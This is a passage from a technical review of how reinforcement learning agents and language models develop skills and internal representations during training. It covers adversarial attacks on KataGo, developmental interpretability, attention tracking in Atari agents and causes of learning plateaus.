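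The agent learned about its teammate's situation and began following its teammate after it had learned the basics of the flag. This order is consistent with the agent using that knowledge to follow, but the probes cannot confirm it. The agent's internal rewards also changed. Early in training, they gave much weight to picking up the flag. Later, the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for letting opponents capture a flag doubled. The rise in home defence may therefore come from the new rewards, stronger opponents or both.

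It is also hard to tell what the population contributed. Probes of the main agent scored 91% at recognising when both flags were lying away from their bases, compared with 70% for an agent trained by ordinary self-play, but the agents also differed in network design and rewards. When the network and rewards were the same, pairs of self-play agents scored nine flags per match in a test without opponents, and pairs of population-trained agents scored 14. Population training also tuned settings such as the learning rate, however, which may explain some of that difference.

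Agents trained with varied partners still had weaknesses. After six hours of practice on one complicated map, two professional game testers could consistently beat a pair of agents by learning which routes the agents preferred and avoiding those. On maps that changed each game, the testers won only 25% of the time.

### A shape that Go programs misjudge

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a network to find weaknesses in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns by self-play, much as AlphaZero does. The adversary played against frozen copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary started with random weights and played against successively later KataGo checkpoints, then against the final network with increasing amounts of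 search.

The first adversary got KataGo's network to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. After Wang and colleagues added a rule against this, a second adversary exploited a deeper weakness by luring KataGo into forming a ring of connected stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. KataGo's predicted chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often drops only one move before the capture.

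This "cyclic" adversary won 97.3% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo plays far beyond human strength. It still won 36 of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. More search helps, but it relies on a value output that misjudges the positions this adversary creates.

The adversary beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs, who would have no chance against KataGo in ordinary play. The three form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. According to earlier theoretical work, such cycles become rare in games like Go as players get stronger. This cycle persisted because self-play never produced an opponent like the adversary, or produced one too rarely to matter.

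It is less clear when the weakness arose in training. The adversary also beat a checkpoint from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, but did poorly against a much earlier one. An attack learned against that early checkpoint worked poorly against the later ones. The misjudgement may have formed in between, or the early network may also misjudge rings but rarely play into the position the adversary needs.

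Wang and colleagues also compared the network's activations on a position containing a ring with those on a position where a single changed stone breaks the ring. The activations were similar up to layer 25, but a few channels differed strongly in layer 26. A later KataGo network trained on ring positions differed from the original in the same channels. These channels are a promising place to look for the cause, but the team did not alter them to see whether KataGo's judgement changed.

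### Attempts to train the weakness away

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions with the cyclic attack under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. This training might have been enough if KataGo had only lacked practice with rings. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others by training new adversaries against each.

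In their own version of adversarial training, the researchers alternated between attack and defence for nine rounds. In each defence phase, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. For their other defence, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant points on the board directly. KataGo's convolutional network works mostly with neighbouring points, and KataGo's developer had suggested that this might make it misjudge large groups.

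| Defence | New attack | Defender's search per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic starting positions (December 2023 network) | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Cyclic starting positions (December 2023 network) | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| More starting positions (May 2024 network) | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
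| Nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and cannot recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. The other attacks all use rings that differ in size, location or the stones inside them. To people, the differences are subtle and do not affect how to defend.

The nine rounds resemble the arms race in hide-and-seek, and the strategies did not cycle. With modest search, each defender usually beat all the earlier adversaries, and each adversary tended to beat all the earlier defenders. But the defender learned to answer particular rings without learning what they have in common. Failing to visit these positions therefore only partly explains the weakness. KataGo can encounter examples of a concept thousands of times without forming the general concept, at least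 with this amount and variety of practice.

Tseng and colleagues conclude that the programs "fail to represent" cyclic shapes. Their experiments measure who wins, so the evidence supports only the narrower claim that the programs do not use the concept reliably. Nobody fitted a probe for the concept, and the difference in layer 26 shows that the activations respond to whether a ring is closed. KataGo may represent some rings correctly, or it may represent them but fail to connect them with the danger of capture.

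The vision transformer's losses make it unlikely that convolution is the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, since an opponent with the same strengths and weaknesses gives the agent little reason to explore. This remains a hypothesis because every program in the comparison learned by self-play. They recommend trying methods that train against a wider set of strategies. They also recommend trying ways to find attacks with less computing power, since attacks took 18 times as much as defences in the nine-round experiment. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one such approach, MADRID, which looks for situations that expose an agent's weaknesses without training an adversary.

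### Experiments that change only the opponents

In the hide-and-seek and Capture the Flag studies, strategies appeared and changed during self-play, but neither study isolated the effect of the opponents. The study with nine rounds of attack and defence deliberately changed the opponents but measured only win rates. Some recent work makes more direct comparisons.

*Search Self-play* (2025) trains two models together, one that sets search tasks and one that solves them. When the researchers froze the task-setter, the solver's reward soon levelled off near 0.9 and the solver began to overfit. Training both models gave the highest average score. This is good evidence that an improving opponent matters, although an opponent that sets tasks has a different role from one that plays the same game.

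*Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) compares the effects of training against different opponents in a card game. The table shows the win rates of two learning methods against three fixed strategies.

| Learning method | Opponents in training | Random | Greedy | Smart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Current self | 90.1% | 64.8% | 43.5% |
| PPO | Earlier checkpoints | 88.7% | 61.6% | 40.6% |
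| Monte Carlo Q | Current self | 80.5% | 50.2% | 32.5% |
| Monte Carlo Q | Earlier checkpoints | 75.4% | 44.1% | 28.8% |
| Monte Carlo Q | Smart only | 77.9% | 46.7% | 29.9% |

Training against the current self works best throughout, and it prepares agents for the Smart strategy even better than practising against Smart alone. According to the paper, old checkpoints make mistakes the agent can already exploit, so games against them waste training time. This result is compatible with the case for a pool of past selves, because it comes from tests against fixed strategies, which measure general strength but do not adapt to exploit an agent's weaknesses. KataGo would also have done very well on such a test, despite its exploitable weaknesses.

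*ShuttleArena* (2026) comes closer to tracking how strategy develops during training. It trains simulated badminton players against recent checkpoints for 3 million steps, then against a broader pool of opponents. Frozen checkpoints play 200 rallies against each of 30 fixed opponents. The study also tests whether players learn to recover their court position as a tactic.

All three comparisons rely on scores or behaviour. To learn how opponents affect internal structure, researchers could train several agents from the same checkpoint, each against a different set of opponents, and apply the same probes and interventions to all of them during training. In Go, this could show whether more varied opponents lead to one general representation of a ring or to a separate response for each kind of ring.

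## Whether methods from supervised learning carry over

Most methods for tracking how a network changes during training come from supervised learning, where the training examples stay the same. A reinforcement learning agent produces much of its own data, so its examples change along with its weights. A jump in the learning curve may come from a change in either the examples or the weights, and a method that works well on supervised networks may not distinguish between the two.

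### Two results from supervised networks

In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues described induction heads in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, a study of transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer's attention heads control which earlier tokens (words or pieces of words) it draws on at each point in a text. An induction head continues a pattern that has already occurred. If a story has mentioned "Vera Lund" and the latest word is "Vera", the head finds the earlier "Vera" and raises the probability of "Lund". The induction head relies on another head, in an earlier layer, that records which token came before each token. Induction heads form abruptly, early in training. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite this as an example of what researchers can learn by examining training step by step.

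A year later, Neel Nanda and colleagues published *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained a small transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. The network soon got its training examples right but failed on new ones for a long time, then suddenly succeeded, a pattern called grokking. Nanda and colleagues found that the finished network represents numbers as positions on a circle and adds them by rotation. They then measured how much of this method was present in earlier checkpoints, and found that it had grown gradually while accuracy on new examples stayed flat. Accuracy jumped only as the network lost its memorised answers. A quantity like this, which tracks a mechanism before its effect shows in the score, is called a progress measure.

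A sudden jump in an agent's score could come from an internal mechanism that formed abruptly or from one that developed gradually. Induction heads formed abruptly, at the same time as behaviour changed, but the mechanism for modular addition developed gradually, even though accuracy changed abruptly.

### The developmental interpretability agenda

Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, proposed to understand trained networks by studying their phase changes one at a time, as biologists explain an organism by following the embryo. Their examples included induction heads and the study of AlphaZero's chess knowledge. Their working hypothesis was that enough of a network's knowledge forms in phase changes to make them a good way to organise the research, though they did not expect all of it to form this way.

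The agenda rests on singular learning theory, which describes an idealised Bayesian learner. Such a learner keeps a probability distribution over all possible weights and updates it as data accumulate. It favours the region of weights with the lowest free energy, which is approximately

$$F = nL + \lambda \log n$$

where $n$ is the number of examples, $L$ is the loss at the region's best point and $\lambda$ is its LLC. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.2 and an LLC of 2, and a complex one has a loss of 0.1 and an LLC of 20. The simple solution has the lower free energy up to about 1,300 examples, and after that the complex one does. The probability of a region falls exponentially with its free energy, so the learner switches rapidly. This is a Bayesian phase transition.

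Singular learning theory describes a distribution over weights, but ordinary training follows a single path through them. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that most sudden changes seen in training are still phase transitions in the theory's sense, because the shape of the loss surface governs both the path and the distribution. They acknowledge that the precise relationship between the two is unknown. Elliott and colleagues extend the theory to reinforcement learning by replacing loss with regret, but they don't resolve how the distribution relates to ordinary training.

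Alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy pointed out the same gap in a review of the agenda. Exact Bayesian inference is computationally intractable, so a theory of it still has to be connected to the methods people use to train networks. She called the agenda one of the most interesting in the field, but was not convinced that phase transitions should be at its centre, because the theory might explain how networks generalise whether or not they learn in jumps.

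The agenda lists ways it could fail. Phase changes might account for only a few important structures, or occur so constantly that nobody can sort them. Each might involve most of the network, or the resulting parts might not add up to an account of the whole. A sceptic can go further and argue that networks learn the most important behaviours through many tiny changes, spread across much of the network, that average out into a gradual one. An S-shaped learning curve does not refute this, because gradual changes can also produce one. If a skill needs two components, and improving one helps only in proportion to the strength of the other, progress is slow while both are weak and fast once both are moderately strong, even though neither changes abruptly.

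John Wentworth, commenting on the proposal, argued that phase changes are worth studying even if they are rare, because extrapolation fails during them. Between phase changes, he argued, an observer can see where behaviour is heading and has time to react.

Evidence from reinforcement learning shows both distinct phases and gradual change. In Elliott and colleagues' study, the network controlling a cheese-seeking mouse passed through distinct phases, but it also simplified gradually during the last one. Looking only at the transitions between phases would have missed this simplification.

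### What each method takes for granted

| Method | Assumption | What reinforcement learning changes | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | Inputs and labels mean the same at every checkpoint | The agent visits new situations, and some labels describe its own future moves | Use fixed situations, or fit new probes to each checkpoint's own episodes |
| Progress measures | Researchers know the finished mechanism | Few agents have a known mechanism | Measure parts of a known circuit in earlier checkpoints |
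| LLC | Researchers can recalculate the loss after small weight changes | A changed policy would visit other situations | Calculate regret exactly, or reweight recorded episodes |
| Susceptibilities | There is a fixed data distribution to shift | The agent generates its own data | Shift a part of the task instead |
| Attention tracking | Saliency shows what the network relies on | Early and late agents see different images | Use fixed images and test the agent's behaviour |

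Both ways of using probes across checkpoints have drawbacks. McGrath and colleagues used the same human chess games at every checkpoint, but these games look unlike anything AlphaZero encountered early in training. Bush and colleagues refitted their probes to each Sokoban checkpoint, but these probes can score higher merely because the agent's moves have become more predictable. One could keep the labels fixed by recording the fully trained agent's routes on a fixed set of levels, then testing how early in training a probe can decode those routes from the network. This would show when knowledge of good routes appears in the network, but it would not track the agent's own plans earlier in training.

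Progress measures need a known mechanism, which rules out most agents. The Sokoban agent is a good candidate because its route-extending kernels are already known. The local learning coefficient (LLC) may give an early signal without a known mechanism. Daniel Murfet, one of the agenda's four authors, said in 2023 that training and test performance lag behind phase transitions, and that in the team's limited experience the learning coefficient changes earlier. His example was a toy supervised model.

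Calculating an LLC requires the loss at many slightly different settings of the weights. In supervised learning, the same examples serve for all of them. An agent with altered weights would act differently and reach other situations, so each setting could require new episodes. Elliott and colleagues avoided this by calculating regret exactly over their whole grid, which is feasible only in tiny worlds. They also give an estimator that reuses recorded episodes:

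$$\hat G(w)=\frac{m_1 g_1+m_2 g_2+\dots+m_n g_n}{n},\qquad m_i=\frac{\Pr(\text{episode } i \mid w)}{\Pr(\text{episode } i \mid w_i)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of recorded episodes, and $g_i$ is the amount by which episode $i$ fell short of the best possible return. The ratio $m_i$ is the episode's probability under the weights of interest, $w$, divided by its probability under the weights that produced it, $w_i$. The environment's probabilities cancel, so the calculation needs only the two policies.

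This gives the right answer on average, but the ratio multiplies over the steps of an episode, so a few episodes can dominate the estimate. A 50-step episode counts 117 times as much if the new policy makes every action 10% more likely, and about 0.005 times as much if it makes every action 10% less likely. Not knowing the best possible return is a smaller problem, because an error there shifts every regret by the same amount and the LLC depends on differences between regrets.

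Susceptibilities had to be redefined for reinforcement learning because the supervised version shifts the distribution of training data, and an agent has no fixed distribution to shift. Elliott and colleagues define three replacements, which shift the starting states, the rewards, or the rules by which actions change the state. Their main experiments shift only the starting states. In the gridworld, this picked out about 20 states that later proved important, but it relied on exact values of regret.

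### Tracking what the agent looks at

Attention tracking in agents usually relies on saliency maps rather than attention heads. These maps estimate how much each part of an input image contributes to the network's output. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) made these maps for checkpoints ten million frames apart. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, the maps were unfocused at first. Later, the policy responded mainly to the ball and the paddle, while the value function also responded to the upper left corner, where the agent could tunnel through the bricks.

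It is easy to read a strategy into these maps. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2020 review by Atrey and colleagues, which found that researchers had tested only 7% of such interpretations experimentally. Beylier and colleagues therefore turn the maps into numbers at each checkpoint and pair them with behavioural tests.

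1. They take 50 game images, the same ones throughout training, and label which pixels belong to each object.
2. In the last hidden layer, they find the units that together account for at least 90% of the output.
3. They trace each unit's activity back to the pixels with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a unit's score among the units that feed it, one layer at a time.
4. They add up the pixels of each object, weighted by how much each unit matters to the output, and average over the images.

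Suppose two units account for 70% and 30% of an output. If the first gets 80% of its activity from the ball and the second gets 10%, the ball's share of the output is $0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.59$.

Since the images never change, any change in the profile comes from the weights. The team also tried new images at each checkpoint and got similar results, so the choice between fixed and new images seems to matter little in these games.

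One study trained ten agents with each of four learning algorithms. In Breakout, agents trained with all four soon shifted their attention from the bricks and the displayed score to the ball and the paddle, before they scored noticeably better. Attention may therefore serve as a rough measure of progress for agents whose mechanism is unknown. Later, agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN, which learn the value of each action, shifted about 60% of their attention back to the bricks, compared with about 20% for agents trained with the policy-gradient methods A2C and PPO.

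In the behavioural test, changing the bricks' colour made DQN and QR-DQN agents fail almost completely, while A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Changing the colours of the score and the wall had no measurable effect on any of them. This shows that attention to the bricks reflected something the agents used, but it doesn't show which part of the network used it.

In all three versions of Pong, agents attended first to the displayed scores, then to the ball or balls, then to the opponent's paddle and finally to their own. An earlier study of the same game, *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics* (2024), also found that attention to the agent's own paddle appears late, as the agent's score rises. When Beylier and colleagues added a second ball that earned no reward, agents kept attending to it and kept playing it in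 tests.

A third experiment is less convincing. An agent learned to use a simulated arm to press the button that matched a colour on a screen, and relied more on information about the arm's joints than on vision. When the team moved the buttons around during training, agents paid more attention to them. Beylier and colleagues take this as evidence that the original agents had overfitted to fixed button positions. But agents trained with moving buttons scored −4.5 on average, compared with 76.4 for those trained with fixed buttons. They had hardly learned the task, so their greater attention to the buttons is weak evidence of how a competent agent would solve it.

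The method also needs people to name the objects in advance. It can show that an agent attends to the ball, but not that it attends to a distance or a speed, because these have no pixels of their own. A threat to the king is a relation between pieces and has no pixels of its own either, so the method is poorly suited to chess concepts.

### Other causes of plateaus and jumps

An agent's learning curve can have a plateau and a jump even when no new circuit forms. One possible cause is luck. If an agent succeeds by accident once in 1,000 episodes on average, its first reward takes an average of 1,000 episodes, but one run in ten succeeds within about 105 and another one in ten needs more than 2,300. If the first success starts the jump, training runs should leave the plateau at widely scattered times. In the text puzzles in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, this kind of luck helps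 decide whether an agent learns a new action at all.

A plateau can also arise without luck. Patel, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *The RL Perceptron*, analyse a "student" that makes $T$ two-way choices per episode, each from the sign of a weighted sum of its inputs. A "teacher" with fixed weights defines the right choices. The student never sees them and gets a reward only if all $T$ choices are right. With very many inputs, chance differences average out, and the overlap $R$ between the student's weights and the teacher's grows at the rate

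$$\frac{dR}{d\alpha}=\frac{\eta}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,(1+\rho)\,P^{\,T-1},\qquad P=1-\frac{\arccos\rho}{\pi}$$

where $\alpha$ is training time, $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\rho$ is the overlap corrected for the length of the student's weights, and $P$ is the chance that a single choice is right. Take $T=12$. At the start $\rho=0$ and $P=\tfrac12$, so the student earns a reward in one episode out of 4,096. When $\rho$ reaches 0.5, $P$ is two thirds, the student earns a reward in one episode out of 130, and $R$ grows more than 35 times as fast. Longer episodes make the plateau longer.

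This student has no hidden layers in which a circuit could form, and its choices don't affect which situations it meets. Rare reward alone produces the plateau and the jump. The timing of the jump is also predictable, unlike that of a lucky first success.

A penalty for failure shortens the plateau in this model, but too large a penalty can trap the student in a poor solution. Rewarding episodes that are mostly correct also speeds up early learning but lowers final accuracy. Patel and colleagues found the same trade-off in Bossfight, a game in which the agent dodges missiles. Agents with one life learned more slowly than agents with four, but eventually overtook them.

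An all-or-nothing reward slows learning, while an all-or-nothing score only changes how learning looks on a plot. Either can produce an apparent plateau, but researchers can easily tell which is the cause by also recording the accuracy of single choices. That accuracy climbs steadily during the plateau if the cause is the score, and stays nearly flat if it is the reward.

Competition between skills is another cause. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, study an agent that faces two situations, each with its own correct action. The policy has separate weights for the two situations and one shared weight, so making the right action more likely in one situation makes it less likely in the other. Let $J_1$ and $J_2$ be the probabilities of acting correctly, and write $u_k$ for $J_k(1-J_k)$, which is largest when the agent is right half the time. The policy gradient then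 changes the first probability at the rate

$$\dot J_1 = u_1\,(2u_1 - u_2)$$

and the second by the same formula with the labels swapped. With $J_1=0.1$ and $J_2=0.3$, the rates are −0.003 and +0.069. The better skill improves and the weaker one gets worse. Once the better skill is nearly perfect it stops interfering, but by then the agent so rarely acts correctly in the other situation that it gets little reward to learn from, and overall performance stalls.

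In the supervised version of this problem, the skills compete just as much but no plateau appears. Supervised examples always include the right answer, whereas the agent learns only when it happens to act correctly. Schaul and colleagues removed the severe plateaus by giving each skill its own network, or by having the agent explore at random instead of following its policy. With eight competing skills, agents typically learned about three together and then the rest one at a time, and each plateau was much longer than the last.

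These agents are very simple, and Schaul and colleagues built the competition into them. Plateaus in Atari games such as Ms. Pac-Man may have the same cause, but this is a hypothesis. They also point out that many deep reinforcement learning agents show no plateaus, perhaps because common training techniques reduce the interference.

### Separating new data from a new mechanism

For a plateau in a real agent, Schaul and colleagues recommend two control experiments, one that changes the network to reduce interference and one that holds the data fixed so that they no longer depend on the policy. Saved checkpoints allow a more precise version, using one from the middle of a plateau and one from just after the jump.

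1. Compare the two policies on the same recorded situations. If they act alike there, the score rose because the agent now reaches other situations, and there may be no new skill to explain.
2. Train copies of the early checkpoint from situations that the late agent reached, but let each copy choose its own actions. Train other copies from the early agent's situations for equally long.
3. Copy one component's activations or weights from the late checkpoint into the early one, and check whether the early agent then acts correctly without further training.

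If the copies in step 2 leave the plateau quickly when they start from the late agent's situations, limited access to those situations was holding the agent back. If they stay on the plateau even though they now often earn rewards, the network probably has to build something before it can improve, and step 3 would help locate it. Letting the copies choose their own actions matters because an agent that trains on the late agent's moves could improve just by imitating them.

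AlphaZero would suit this test. One could start self-play games for the 16,000-step checkpoint from positions that the 64,000-step checkpoint reached, and see whether king safety gains weight in the value output sooner than usual. KataGo's developer used similar starting positions to teach it about cyclic groups, but did so as a defence rather than to study development.

All of this requires several training runs, because one run cannot separate a cause from an accident of timing.

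### Chance in the timing of emergence

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the timing of a skill's emergence can vary, even when the network doesn't generate its own data. The team examined Pythia, a family of language models with published checkpoints, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten random initialisations per size. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The team counted the skill as learned at the first checkpoint where the correct next token was the most probable one.

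Some of the smaller models never learned to continue the sequence. At each of the two largest sizes, all ten models learned it, but at different points in training. Larger models learned earlier on average. In a typical run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between two consecutive checkpoints, which were usually 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000.

To find out what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues ran the checkpoint from just before the jump with attention patterns copied from the checkpoint just after it. Copying the patterns of the 16 most influential heads recovered most of the missing performance, which is causal evidence that learning where to attend was the bottleneck. But the two checkpoints are adjacent, so the experiment doesn't show how early the rest of the mechanism was in place.

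In a smaller experiment that allowed a stronger intervention, the team trained one-layer transformers to compute each bit of an output from three of 16 input bits. The loss fell in steps. The team examined one step closely and found that it occurred when two attention heads learned which inputs mattered for one output bit. When the team biased the heads towards the correct inputs from the start, the model learned the whole task smoothly and almost at once. Models with different initialisations learned the output bits in different orders.

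A single reinforcement learning run is weak evidence about when a circuit or concept emerges. The checkpoint curves for the Sokoban agent come from one training run, so the point at which its plan became readable may partly reflect chance. AlphaZero's concepts appeared at similar times in repeated runs, which suggests that chance affects their timing less, perhaps because each broad concept depends on many smaller skills and the random variation in when those are learned averages out.

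Averages can also hide jumps within a single run. Biderman and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kangaslahti and colleagues in which a language model's loss curve was smooth even though the model gained particular skills suddenly. The researchers saw these jumps only when they separated the examples by type. An agent's average reward over many tasks could hide sudden gains in the same way.

### Reinforcement learning of language models

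Developers first pretrain a language model to predict text, which is supervised in the sense that the right next token is always available. They often then use reinforcement learning, for example from human feedback (RLHF), where the reward reflects people's judgements of the model's answers. The checkpoint results on Pythia, which concern pretraining, show that attention patterns can form suddenly and at partly random times, but not whether reinforcement learning creates new ones.

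The mouse and AlphaZero started from random weights, so any structure in them formed during reinforcement learning. The question changes in the second stage because a pretrained language model already contains a great deal of structure. If its score on a task jumps, the model may have built a new circuit, combined old ones, or just begun to use an existing one more often. The attention-copying experiment could help to distinguish these cases. If the model from before reinforcement learning solves the task once it receives a few attention patterns from the later model, most of the circuitry it needed was already there.

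Pretraining also affects how long a plateau lasts. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at each problem and learns only if at least one succeeds. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the model learns from fewer than one problem in 100, but at 5% it learns from about one in three. So a small difference in the model's ability after pretraining could determine whether a skill seems to emerge suddenly or to improve from the start of training.

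Elliott and colleagues discuss extending susceptibilities to RLHF, but their experiments use the gridworld, where they could calculate regret exactly. For a language model, an episode is a whole answer, and there are too many possible answers to enumerate. The estimator that reuses recorded episodes becomes less reliable as answers get longer. If a small weight change makes every token in a 1,000-token answer 1% more likely, the answer's weight in the estimate grows about 21,000 times. Measuring shorter stretches of text, or only small changes to the policy, would reduce the problem but might miss effects that build up over a long answer.

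The architectures also differ. Elliott and colleagues tested their method on a small convolutional network, and the Sokoban circuit is also in a convolutional agent, while much of the recent work on circuits concerns transformers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists the transfer of such methods beyond transformers as an open problem. For language models, the methods have to transfer the other way, from small agents trained by reward to large transformers.

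Biderman and colleagues argue that the field too often treats RLHF as a way to fix behaviour whose origins nobody has studied. They propose three increasingly hard goals: to predict a property of a model before training ends, to intervene when training is going in an undesirable direction, and to design training that reliably produces the desired property. Studies of pretraining have made some progress towards the first goal. For example, a model's own intermediate checkpoints are better predictors of which text it will have memorised by the end of training than smaller, fully trained models are. Testing the same idea in reinforcement learning would require checkpoints from several runs, a fixed set of prompts, and a record of which attempts earned a reward.
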